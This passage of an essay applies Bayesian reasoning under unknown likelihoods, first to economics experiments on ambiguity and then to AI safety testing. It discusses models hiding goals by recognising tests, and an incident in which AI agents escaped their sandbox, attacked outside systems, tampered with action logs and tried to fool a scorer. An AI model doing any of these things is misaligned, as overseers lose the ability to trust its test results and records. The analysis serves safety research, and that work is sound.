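Economists have run laboratory experiments on how people treat evidence when they can't tell how reliable it is. Some economic models assume that people apply the generalized Bayes rule and then prepare for the worst case, and experiments can test that assumption. The results can't settle how people should update, because most people could be making the same mistake.

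### A test that doesn't need the likelihood

If the likelihood is unknown, an experimenter can't calculate the correct posterior and compare it with a subject's answer. *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (Epstein and Halevy, 2023) instead tests whether a subject's answers are consistent with each other. A Bayesian's prior is a weighted average of her possible posteriors, which is called the martingale property of beliefs. An experimenter can check it by asking for a subject's opinion before the evidence and after each possible result.

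Epstein and Halevy's "payoff urn" held ten balls, and was equally likely to contain nine red and one black or nine black and one red. Each subject chose a colour and could win $20 if a ball of that colour was drawn. To measure how much she valued this bet, they offered her other bets with known chances of winning the same prize. If she was indifferent between her own bet and a 40% chance, for example, they recorded a value of 0.4.

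She then heard about a second urn, the "signal urn", which held the same ten balls plus equal numbers of extra red and black ones. She valued her bet again, once supposing that a ball from the signal urn matched her colour and once supposing that it didn't. For the control group, the signal urn had five extra balls of each colour. For the other group it had either none or 45 of each, and nobody said how probable each was. The more extra balls there are, the less a draw reveals about the payoff urn:

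| Extra balls in the signal urn | Chance of winning after a matching ball | Chance of winning after a non-matching ball |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of each colour | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| None | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 45 of each colour | 0.53 | 0.47 |

A Bayesian in the second group could weight the last two rows however she liked. With equal weights, her values would be 0.68 and 0.32. If she were 75% confident that the urn had 45 extra balls of each colour, they would be 0.60 and 0.40. Both pairs average 0.5, her chance of winning before the draw. But a cautious person might assume that good news is weak evidence and bad news is strong evidence. Her values would be 0.53 and 0.18, which average 0.36, and no weighting of the two rows could produce them.

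Epstein and Halevy ran the experiment in Toronto in 2018. The 154 subjects received $7 for attending, up to $3 for answering comprehension questions correctly, and whatever they won on one of their choices. The main analysis leaves out 25 people whose answers suggested confusion. In the control group, 30 of 60 subjects (50%) broke the rule, meaning that the average of their two later values was more than 2.5 percentage points away from their original value. In the group with the ambiguous signal, 47 of 69 (68%) did. Most of the difference came from people whose later values averaged too low, as the cautious person's do.

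The difference is statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.018), but with groups this small the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 35 percentage points. Half of the control group failed even though they knew exactly what was in the signal urn, so not knowing the likelihood made an already common failure more common.

Some subjects may have failed the test because they dislike or misunderstand two-stage lotteries. The original bet had a winning chance of exactly one half, but many subjects valued it at less. In the group with the ambiguous signal, 16 of the 32 people who valued the bet at about 0.5 passed the test, compared with 6 of the other 37.

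Passing doesn't show that someone drew the right conclusion, because a subject who ignored the signal and answered 0.5 each time would pass. A person who keeps a range of credences and values bets by the lower end will fail whenever the range is wide enough, so a philosopher who thinks such ranges are rational need not take failure as a sign of irrationality.

### Messages that may be true or false

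Shishkin and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ambiguous information and dilation*, tested whether people behave as if their credences dilate. A computer drew a ball from an urn containing 50 balls of each of two colours. It also drew a chip from a bag of 100 chips in two colours, in unknown proportions. The chip's colour determined whether the computer told the subject the ball's true colour or the wrong one. The subject then chose a colour to bet on and stated how much money she would accept instead of a bet that paid $20 if she was right.

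This is White's painted coin example with money at stake. Suppose a subject thinks the probability r that the message is true could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The generalized Bayes rule dilates her credence in red from 0.5 to that whole range, whatever the message. Under the worst-case rule, the expected payout of her bet then falls from $10 to $4, whichever colour she chooses. Dempster's rule produces the same range, because every function in her set gives each message a probability of one half. Both rules predict that ambiguity-averse people will value the bet less after any message, and that ambiguity-seeking people, who prefer unknown probabilities, will value it more.

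According to Shishkin and Ortoleva's 2019 working paper, 91 Princeton undergraduates took part. Each received $25 plus the outcome of one randomly selected question, and average earnings were $35.20. The researchers classified the subjects by comparing how they valued bets on the 50/50 urn and on an urn with an unknown mixture. After excluding two people who had repeatedly made choices that could only lose them money, they found the following changes in the value of the bet on the 50/50 urn:

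| Attitude to ambiguity | Subjects | Lowered their value | Didn't change it | Raised it | Median change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averse | 35 | 31% | 57% | 11% | $0 |
| Neutral | 37 | 3% | 68% | 30% | $0 |
| Seeking | 17 | 12% | 29% | 59% | +$1 |

Most ambiguity-averse subjects therefore didn't do what the theory predicts, but most ambiguity-seeking subjects did. The finding about ambiguity-seeking subjects is less secure, because there were only 17 of them and the researchers used each person's first valuation of the 50/50 urn both to classify her and to measure the change. Shishkin and Ortoleva acknowledge that someone who accidentally stated too low a value at first would look ambiguity-seeking and would also seem to raise her value after the message. Someone who stated too high a value at first would look ambiguity-averse and would seem to lower it afterward, so this kind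 of error can't explain why the ambiguity-averse subjects didn't lower their values.

The subjects could also accept a smaller prize to avoid seeing the message, just as the traveller would pay to have the departure board covered. About 37% of the ambiguity-averse subjects were willing to do this, but so were 43% of the ambiguity-neutral subjects, who should be indifferent to the message according to the theory. Some people may have found the message a nuisance.

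Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest two explanations. One is that people use a different updating rule. Under a rule developed by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, before the message arrives, a person chooses whichever plan for responding to the possible messages looks best, and then follows it. An ambiguity-averse person would plan to ignore the message, and an ambiguity-seeking one would plan to use it. This rule resembles Grünwald and Halpern's advice to choose a policy before looking at the evidence.

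The other explanation is that people first decide whether a message is worth processing, and update in the usual way only if it is. The subjects didn't ignore messages in general. They had to click on the colour named in the message, and when the payoff urn itself had an unknown mixture, 34% of the ambiguity-averse subjects raised their value in response to a message and 17% lowered it, though the theory makes no general prediction for that case.

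The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, since both predict that ambiguity-averse people will leave their value for the 50/50 urn unchanged. A subject might also have treated the message as equally likely to be true or false, which would leave her credence at 0.5. That would be odd for someone who had just shown a dislike of unknown mixtures, but people are sometimes inconsistent.

The results are evidence against the hypothesis that people's credences both dilate and feed into a worst-case rule applied afresh after each message. They are weaker evidence against dilation alone, because the researchers measured prices rather than credences. A person could lose all confidence about the colour of the ball and still ask the same price for her bet because she had decided on it in advance.

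### Mixed evidence on dilation

Other experiments haven't produced a clear answer. In *An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity*, Wada and Kato (2024) asked 66 Japanese undergraduates to price a bet that paid 1,500 yen if a blue ball came out of an urn with an unknown mixture of blue and white balls. The students also priced the bet supposing that someone had already drawn a blue ball, or a white one, and put it back. Wada and Kato's theory predicts that ambiguity-averse people will lower their price after either colour and that ambiguity-seeking people will raise it. The students tended to do the opposite.

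However, this is weak evidence against dilation. The prediction assumes that, ambiguity aside, people learn nothing from the first ball. But an ordinary Bayesian who doesn't know the mixture should become more confident of blue after seeing a blue ball. In fact, 22 students gave a higher price after blue than after white, and 14 did the reverse. The experiment also has a statistical problem like the one in Shishkin and Ortoleva's. A student who carelessly gave a high price for the original bet would look ambiguity-seeking and then seem to lower her price.

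In a second experiment, Wada and Kato filled an urn in front of the subjects and drew from it twice. The prices again showed no dilation, but more subjects said they felt confused after the second draw than after the first. Wada and Kato take this as an indirect sign of dilation, though a person can feel confused for many other reasons.

Christopher Kops and Illia Pasichnichenko obtained a result that fits the theory better. According to *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022), subjects chose between two options, and a dilating signal was relevant to only one. That option paid slightly more in every case, but subjects preferred the other. When they could choose whether to see the signal, they preferred not to.

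In their own experiment, Kellner and colleagues asked people to guess a number between 0 and 100, and paid them more the closer they came. One message meant that the number was below 50. If it was 50 or above, people instead received one of two symbols. One symbol meant that the number was between 50 and a known threshold c, and the other meant that it was between c and 100, but the colour of a ball drawn from an urn determined which symbol meant which. For some subjects the urn contained equal numbers of red and blue balls, and for others the mixture was unknown.

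If both colours are equally likely, a subject who sees either symbol learns only that the number is at least 50, so her best guess is 75 whatever the value of c. Suppose c = 96. The symbol might mean that the number is between 50 and 96, which would make 73 the best guess, or that it is between 96 and 100, which would make 98 the best guess. A Bayesian gives the second meaning little weight because few numbers lie between 96 and 100, and still guesses 75. A subject who follows the worst-case rule chooses the guess that has the same expected error under either meaning, which is about 84. If c = 54, that guess is about 66. People who follow the worst-case rule should therefore guess higher when c is higher.

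The 119 subjects were students in Mannheim and Düsseldorf, who earned €9.56 on average. Kellner and colleagues focused on the 57 who did well on simpler versions of the task. When the mixture was unknown, each one-point increase in c raised the guesses of the ambiguity-averse subjects in this group by 0.126 points, after adjusting for their tendency to guess close to any number they had just seen. This effect is statistically significant but much smaller than the 0.35 to 0.42 that the worst-case rule predicts. The effect was not significant among ambiguity-neutral subjects.

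With the known mixture, the estimate for ambiguity-averse subjects was 0.096, which isn't significantly different from either zero or 0.126. Ambiguity-neutral subjects made only 30 guesses with an unknown mixture, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. The experiment therefore gives the theory some support, but doesn't show that the unknown mixture caused the effect.

Kellner and colleagues suggest that their results are compatible with Shishkin and Ortoleva's if people ignore a message only when they expect it to have no value. The messages in Kellner and colleagues' experiment were worth reading because they always revealed whether the number was above or below 50. This explanation is plausible, but it would mean that people who read a message for its useful part can't then disregard the ambiguous part.

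### Sources of high or low accuracy

In the experiments on dilation, a message could count for or against a hypothesis, but people often know that a source is at least somewhat reliable without knowing how reliable. In an invented example, a share is equally likely to rise or fall, and an analyst predicts a rise. It is equally probable that he is right 90% of the time and that he is right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. A Bayesian should then have a credence of 0.7 in a rise, the same as if she knew he was right 70% of the time.

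In *Learning from Unknown Information Sources*, Liang (2025) found that laboratory subjects reacted less to sources of uncertain accuracy than to comparable sources of known medium accuracy. The difference was greater for good news than for bad news. He found the same pattern in how share prices respond to earnings forecasts, counting analysts with no forecasting record as uncertain sources. The market data may be harder to interpret, because investors could reasonably expect a newcomer to be less accurate than average.

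The worst-case rule alone can't explain this. An investor who hoped for a rise and followed the rule would assume that good news came from the useless analyst and bad news from the accurate one. Her credence in a rise would be 0.5 after good news and 0.1 after bad, so she would overreact to bad news. Liang's subjects underreacted to both, though less to bad news. He therefore combines aversion to uncertain accuracy with a general insensitivity to such sources.

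*A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information* (2020) offers another description, in which people replace each likelihood in Bayes' rule with the highest value it might have. For the analyst's prediction of a rise, a is at most 0.9 and b is at most 0.5, so the posterior is 0.9/1.4, or 0.64 instead of 0.7. In Shishkin and Ortoleva's experiment, with r between 0.2 and 0.8, both likelihoods would be 0.8 and the message would leave credence unchanged, as it did for most of their subjects. The rule is poor advice, though, because it combines the a of an accurate analyst with the b of a useless one. It also treats good and bad news alike, so in this example it doesn't explain why people discount good news more.

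Epstein and Halevy's results suggest the opposite about good and bad news. In their group with the ambiguous signal, about three-quarters of subjects valued the bet at less than 0.68 after a matching ball, which is an underreaction to good news if the two signal urns are equally probable. But 64 of 69 valued it at well over 0.32 after a non-matching ball, so underreaction to bad news was even more common. These figures don't measure how far each subject was from the benchmarks of 0.68 and 0.32. The benchmarks also assume that the two urns are equally probable, and someone who thought the urn probably had 45 extra balls of each colour should react weakly to both kinds of news.

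Studies also disagree about who reacts unusually. Epstein and Halevy found that people who undervalued the original two-stage bet were more likely to fail their test. In an earlier version of his study, Liang found no correlation between how people reacted to sources of uncertain accuracy and how they valued bets with uncertain odds. Peysakhovich and Karmarkar, in *Asymmetric effects of favorable and unfavorable information on decision-making under ambiguity*, found that favourable information greatly increased how much people valued an ambiguous prospect. But the information they gave was incomplete rather than of doubtful reliability, and people may treat the two differently.

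### Advice from an unexplained AI system

In all these experiments, the subjects knew roughly how the evidence arose, even if they didn't know the mixture in an urn. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied a case where people may know almost nothing about this data-generating process (DGP). They showed 377 people in the United States up to 160 photographs of faces and asked how probable it was that each person was over 21. Participants then received an AI system's prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answers. A randomly selected answer determined each participant's bonus, under a scoring rule designed to reward honesty.

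The participants moved towards the AI system's recommendation by 7 percentage points on average. They hardly moved if they were already confident and the system agreed with them. They moved most if they were confident and it disagreed, and somewhat less if they were unsure.

If the likelihood ratio is the same for every photograph, Bayes' rule instead predicts that people who were unsure will change their credence the most. For example, if the ratio is 3 in favour of "over 21", a credence of 0.5 should rise to 0.75, but a credence of 0.05 should rise only to 0.14. Kovach and colleagues found that another model fitted the average answers better. In this model, a person treats the recommendation as a requirement that her credence be above or below some threshold. If her credence already meets the requirement, she leaves it alone. Otherwise, she moves it part of the way towards the nearest credence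 that does.

However, a Bayesian could produce much the same pattern by using different likelihoods for different faces. Someone who is confident that a face is under 21 may think the photograph is easy and that the AI system would rarely get it wrong. A recommendation that contradicts their view would then be much stronger evidence than it would be for a difficult photograph. Kovach and colleagues accept that there is no unique Bayesian answer when people don't know how a recommendation arises. They show that if the likelihoods can vary in this way, a Bayesian model can fit almost any change from a credence between 0 and 1. It can't explain why people moved away from 0 or 1, since no evidence should change complete certainty. But a participant who drags a slider to 0 may mean only that something is very unlikely.

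About half of the participants received details of the system's training, its overall accuracy, and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21. These rates are the likelihoods a and b, averaged over all the faces. The same three patterns appeared in this group, so the lack of published accuracy figures can't fully explain how people responded to the advice.

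## What safety tests and incidents show about hidden goals in AI systems

Researchers who test new AI systems want to know whether a model has hidden goals, meaning aims that it would act on only if it expected nobody to notice. They give the model opportunities to deceive a user or break a rule, and observe what it does. But a model with hidden goals would have a reason to behave well in a test, and nobody knows how often it would manage to. So when a model passes, researchers don't know the likelihood of that evidence under the hypothesis that the model has hidden goals.

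Suppose a researcher assigns a prior of p = 0.1 to the hypothesis H that a model has hidden goals. She thinks an honest model would pass a certain test only 90% of the time (b = 0.9), because it is occasionally careless, and that a concealing model would pass between 30% and 100% of the time (a is between 0.3 and 1). All the numbers in this calculation are invented.

| How often a concealing model passes | Credence in hidden goals after a pass | Credence after a failure |
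| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.036 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.110 | 0 |

Since the range for a includes values above and below b, she can't tell from either result whether to become more or less confident of H. If a model with hidden goals often fails the test, a pass reduces her credence in H by almost two-thirds. If such a model never fails, a pass slightly raises her credence and a failure proves the model honest, because only an honest model can fail.

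Now suppose other researchers measure how often models recognise that they are in a test, and this convinces her that a concealing model would recognise between 20% and 60% of tests. She assumes that it would pass every test it recognised and 30% of the rest. If it recognises a share r of the tests, then

a = r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.7r

This puts a between 0.44 and 0.72. A pass now lowers her credence to between 0.052 and 0.082, and a failure raises it to between 0.24 and 0.38, so she knows which way each result moves her credence even though she still doesn't know a. On these assumptions, a pass counts against hidden goals as long as a concealing model would recognise fewer than about 86% of tests.

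She could have run more tests of the same kind instead. Suppose the model passes ten in a row, and the results are independent for any given value of a. Without the measurement of test recognition, her credence would be anywhere from two in a million to 0.24. The top of the range is higher than after one pass because an honest model has only a 35% chance of passing all ten, while a perfect deceiver is certain to. With the measurement, the range would be 0.0001 to 0.012. More tests therefore help a lot once she knows something about recognition, but before that they mostly widen the range.

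Similar tests probably aren't independent, though. A model that recognises one may recognise them all. Suppose a concealing model has a probability between 0.2 and 0.6 of recognising all ten tests, and otherwise recognises none. Ten passes then leave her credence between 0.06 and 0.16, so she no longer knows whether they should raise or lower it. How recognition varies between kinds of test therefore matters too. Ideally, she would record recognition separately for each test, because a pass raises her credence to 0.11 if a concealing model would have recognised the test and lowers it to 0.036 if it wouldn't have.

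The calculation also depends heavily on how often an honest model would pass. If that were only 70% of the time, a pass would give a credence of 0.065 to 0.103, so it could either lower or raise the credence in a hidden goal. The 30% pass rate for unrecognised tests is also a guess, and it is too low for some hidden goals. A model that secretly favoured one company's products would pass a test about stealing passwords as often as an honest model. Finally, r is the recognition rate of a concealing model, but researchers measure the models they have, which may all be honest. A concealing model might look harder for signs of a test, or mention them less.

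### How often models recognise tests

Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe how they tested it. Several cards from 2026 report on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers often measure it by searching for remarks about being tested in the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks that employees had given to earlier models. OpenAI gave Astra the same conversations up to the last step, let it continue, and used another model to simulate the software tools' responses. Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models, was 0.76%. Those conversations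 were real work, so some remarks about being tested are mistaken.

In the same simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Astra may have behaved better only when it suspected a test. If so, the difference should shrink when those runs are left out. But when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain Astra's better record, although unvoiced suspicion still might.

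Tests designed to tempt a model are easier to recognise. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, ran Astra through six such scenarios. Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high setting for reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the first of these settings. Apollo concluded that, given these rates and the three days it had for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned or misaligned. (A model is aligned to the extent that it does what its developers and users intend.)

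Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Suppose Astra recognised the test in half of its runs and falsified nothing in those. Its rate in the other half would still be only about 0.34%, compared with Sol's 36%. So the improvement is real if Astra usually mentions the tests it recognises, but Apollo's caution makes sense if Astra often recognises tests without mentioning it.

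Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has evidence that a model can suspect it is being tested without saying so. It looked for signs of this awareness in a model's internal activity as well as its output. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, the internal signs appeared in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Counted by conversational turn, 6.5% showed awareness only internally and 0.8% only in the output, while another 9.4% were unclear. A search of the output alone would have missed most of the clear cases. Anthropic again reported that awareness was significant and not always verbalised in the later Mythos 5.

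The table puts the measured rates into the formula to give a rough idea of how much they matter. It treats each rate as the share of tests a concealing model would recognise, and keeps the invented figures of 30%, 90% and a prior of 0.1.

| Measurement | Rate | Credence in hidden goals after one pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Astra, simulated coding tasks, voiced | 9.6% | 0.043 |
| Mythos Preview, behavioural tests, internal signs | 29% | 0.058 |
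| Astra, Apollo's tests, voiced | 50.6% | 0.075 |

A pass lowers credence in every row, but the result in the last row is less certain. If Astra mentioned fewer than about six in ten of the tests it recognised, its true rate of recognising tests in Apollo's scenarios would be above 86%, and a pass would count slightly in favour of hidden goals. Nobody has published that fraction for Astra, so Apollo's refusal to draw a conclusion is reasonable for its own tests. It would be too cautious for the coding simulation, where the true rate would have to be about nine times the voiced rate for a pass to count in favour of hidden goals.

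OpenAI also tracks metagaming, a broader category than test awareness, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Metagaming increased slightly during Astra's training, as it had during Sol's, though the amount varied between datasets. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons this way much like tests it saw during training. It warns that the reasoning may not stay visible in the chain of thought, so a later fall in the measured rate could mean either that models suspect tests less often or that they write down their suspicions less often.

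To measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers can suppress the model's internal signs of awareness and run the test again. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and found that some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly. This is closer to the missing number than counting the model's remarks about being tested, because it compares the same model with more and less awareness. A modest rise suggests that most passes don't depend on recognition, provided the suppression worked and didn't disturb anything else.

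A failure can also be hard to interpret when the model suspects that its surroundings are simulated. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. A model that attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake might be harmless in real use. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that part of their environment was simulated, and then acted outside their permitted limits.

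An honest model that treats a simulation as a game will fail more than 10% of the time. If it fails 30% of the time, the credence in hidden goals after a failure is 0.09 to 0.17, instead of 0.24 to 0.38. The large effect of clearer instructions also suggests that the model interprets its permissions broadly, though a model with hidden goals might become more careful too once the rule was explicit.

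### How developers use the results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates the risk from misaligned behaviour as very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. It reports elevated evaluation awareness, though less than in some other recent models, and Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions. Anthropic's main precaution was to make the tests realistic, using real codebases and material from real sessions in which a model would have had a good opportunity to undermine the company's work. This is an attempt to reduce r, and in the invented example, reducing r from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers the credence after a pass from 0.082 to 0.052.

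A single pass therefore isn't enough to lower a credence of 0.1 to "very low". But Anthropic is rating the risk of seriously harmful outcomes, and a model could have hidden goals without the ability or opportunity to do much harm. Anthropic also uses evidence from monitoring Opus 5 in internal use. It found attempts to get around restrictions, or to gain improper access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and judged that these were aimed at finishing the user's task. Such monitoring avoids artificial test scenarios, but a model waiting for a rare opportunity would look good there too.

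The outline of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the earlier Opus 4.6 corresponds closely to the parts of Bayes' rule. Its first claim covers prior expectations, based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and how hard it is to produce a subtly misaligned model even on purpose. The second covers the results of the alignment tests. The third is that the model cannot undermine those tests, and the headings under it include the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and its evaluation awareness. This third claim supplies the missing likelihood, *a*. If a concealing model would be too clumsy to pass reliably, *a* is low and a pass is good evidence against concealment.

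This argument gets weaker as models improve, because it relies partly on their limitations. In tests, Opus 5 was better at acting covertly than some recent models, though worse than Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that this didn't reduce its confidence relative to earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also gives a rating of very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. Readers of a verbal rating like this are like a juror who hears an expert's conclusion in words, because they can't work out what would follow from a different recognition rate.

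OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) instead compares two models. It describes Astra as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor, because Astra's chain of thought is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. Comparing two models avoids some of the difficulty. If both recognised tests equally often and responded in the same way, recognition would be unlikely to explain why one did better. But Astra mentions tests more than three times as often as Sol in the coding simulation, so the effect of recognition doesn't simply cancel out.

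The drop in monitorability also affects both likelihoods. A concealing model with an uninformative chain of thought is more likely to pass any test that relies on reading the chain of thought, and the recognition counts rely on reading it too. OpenAI says it interprets the test results alongside the remaining failures, evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. It was confident enough to release Astra, and added monitoring of how customers use it. It doesn't publish an estimate of how often a concealing model would have passed the tests.

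### The break-in at Hugging Face

Unlike safety tests, incidents aren't designed to separate one hypothesis from another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was internally evaluating its models' hacking skills. The models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were operating under reduced safeguards, and an internal research model was mainly responsible.

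How strongly the break-in supports the view that the models had hidden goals depends on how probable it was under other explanations. One of these is score-seeking, in which a model does whatever it expects to earn a high score on its task, whether or not the developers would allow it. For this comparison, H is narrowed to mean that the models had a hidden goal beyond their scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher's priors are 0.1 for H, 0.5 for score-seeking and 0.4 for neither. She thinks the evaluations would lead to a break-in with probability 0.05 under score-seeking and 0.001 if neither is true.

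| Probability of a break-in under H | Credence in H afterwards | Credence in score-seeking afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The first row would be right if a model with a hidden goal would avoid an attack likely to expose it, and the last row would be right if such a model would take a chance to get outside its developer's systems. In the middle row, the break-in is equally probable under H and score-seeking, but her credence in H still rises because her credence in "neither" has fallen almost to zero.

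The number of agents tested also affects how much an attack reveals about their motives. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that each work on a task using software tools. Suppose there were 20,000, acting independently, and that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting such an attack under one explanation and a 1 in 10,000 chance under another. The probability that at least one would start an attack is then practically 1 under the first explanation and 0.86 under the second. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.16, even though each agent is ten times as likely to start an attack under the first explanation. The fact that an attack happened is therefore poor evidence about motives, and the details of what the agents did are more useful.

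Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass a hacking benchmark named ExploitGym. OpenAI said that the agents had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the evaluation problem. In August, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

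They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that the benchmark's developers had unintentionally made impossible. These agents wanted a general way to make the scorer accept a false solution, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. They recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, so an innocent misunderstanding of the rules doesn't explain their behaviour well.

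Score-seeking predicts this motive. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 that the models' chains of thought would discuss the scorer and show no sign of any other aim. Under H, the probability might be only 0.1 if the models wrote candidly about their goals, or 0.9 if they hid their goals in their chains of thought too. In the middle row of the last table, the odds of H against score-seeking were 1 to 5. The finding would leave them somewhere between 1 to 45 and 1 to 5. The finding can therefore weaken the case for a goal beyond the score, but how much depends on how far we can trust the models' chains of thought.

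There is some reason to trust the agents' chains of thought here. Of the agents whose transcripts the investigators examined, at least 20% were interested in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% did so on a small scale. But they didn't seem interested in disguising their chains of thought, even though they wrote openly there about deceiving the scorer. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. In the cases they saw, the agents always said they were tampering to fool the automated scorer rather than people. Activity directed at Hugging Face also fell sharply after many runs had ended and the attack had produced little that would help with the scorer, as one would expect if the scorer was what the agents cared about.

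Other details fit a simple version of score-seeking less well. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of success to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't normally do that, although some of these agents believed they could no longer get a valid score anyway. Wijk and colleagues also describe a general inclination to help other agents. One investigator later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence about being surprised by the attack. As with Brewster's absorption lines, the surprise may suggest that the right explanation wasn't among those considered. That explanation could be a tendency to adopt a group's aims, which differs from both a hidden goal the models had all along and the pursuit of individual scores.

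The disagreement is partly about what counts as a hidden goal. A model that pursues a high score and tries to conceal how it got one has a goal that it hides from the scorer. The incident is strong evidence for H if H includes such goals. But if H means a lasting aim that the model would pursue against its developer's wishes even with no score at stake, the known motive is mild evidence against H or no evidence at all. Both kinds of goal can matter for safety, since score-seeking was enough to cause a real break-in. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, and traced the behaviour back to May.

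The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, too many to read, so they relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which they warn were often unreliable. They couldn't run their own experiments on the model mainly responsible. Their remit also excluded three questions that would help separate the explanations: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants future inquiries to examine whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If researchers found that training had rewarded similar cheating, that would be enough to explain the score-seeking. H would become much more plausible if the same models broke rules where there was nothing to score.

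OpenAI based a new test on the incident, in which a model works on extremely difficult hacking problems and could instead attack something outside its task. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol's rate was 55.4%. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match this test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

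If Sol is a fair guide to how a score-seeking model behaves, a long run of passes is strong evidence that Astra isn't score-seeking in the same way. It is weaker evidence against another kind of hidden goal, because a model concealing such a goal might see no benefit in attacking the bait. OpenAI found much more metagaming in this test than in its coding simulation. But Astra's metagaming seemed mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol also reasoned about the bait. If Astra's chain of thought is a good guide to its reasoning, this makes it harder to explain away the zero by saying that Astra spotted the trap. OpenAI warns that the result doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

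## Estimates of AI catastrophe when the evidence is hard to weigh

Forecasters who have heard the same arguments about advanced AI can differ by a factor of 250 in their estimates of its danger. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to discuss whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that the median estimate was initially 0.1% among the 11 sceptics and 25% among the 11 concerned participants. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

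Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The concerned participants were all specialists. Staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended them. The Institute chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the two groups doesn't show how far specialists in general disagree.

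The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. By the end, the median estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% in the concerned group. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

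Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to think were of little use for forecasting.

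### How much a persuasive argument proves

We can treat the dispute about theoretical arguments as a dispute about a likelihood. Let H be the hypothesis that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and let E be the evidence that people have found an argument for H that many thoughtful people believe and nobody has decisively refuted. A perfect reasoner would just check the argument, but someone who can't check every step has to treat its persuasiveness as evidence, as the traveller did with the rumour in the queue. They have to ask how likely it is that such a persuasive argument would exist if H were false. This probability is b, which nobody has measured.

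Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups have a prior of 0.001 and agree that an argument this persuasive would probably exist if the danger were real, so a = 0.9. They disagree only about b.

| Probability of such an argument if H is false (b) | Likelihood ratio | Credence in H |
| --- | --- | --- |
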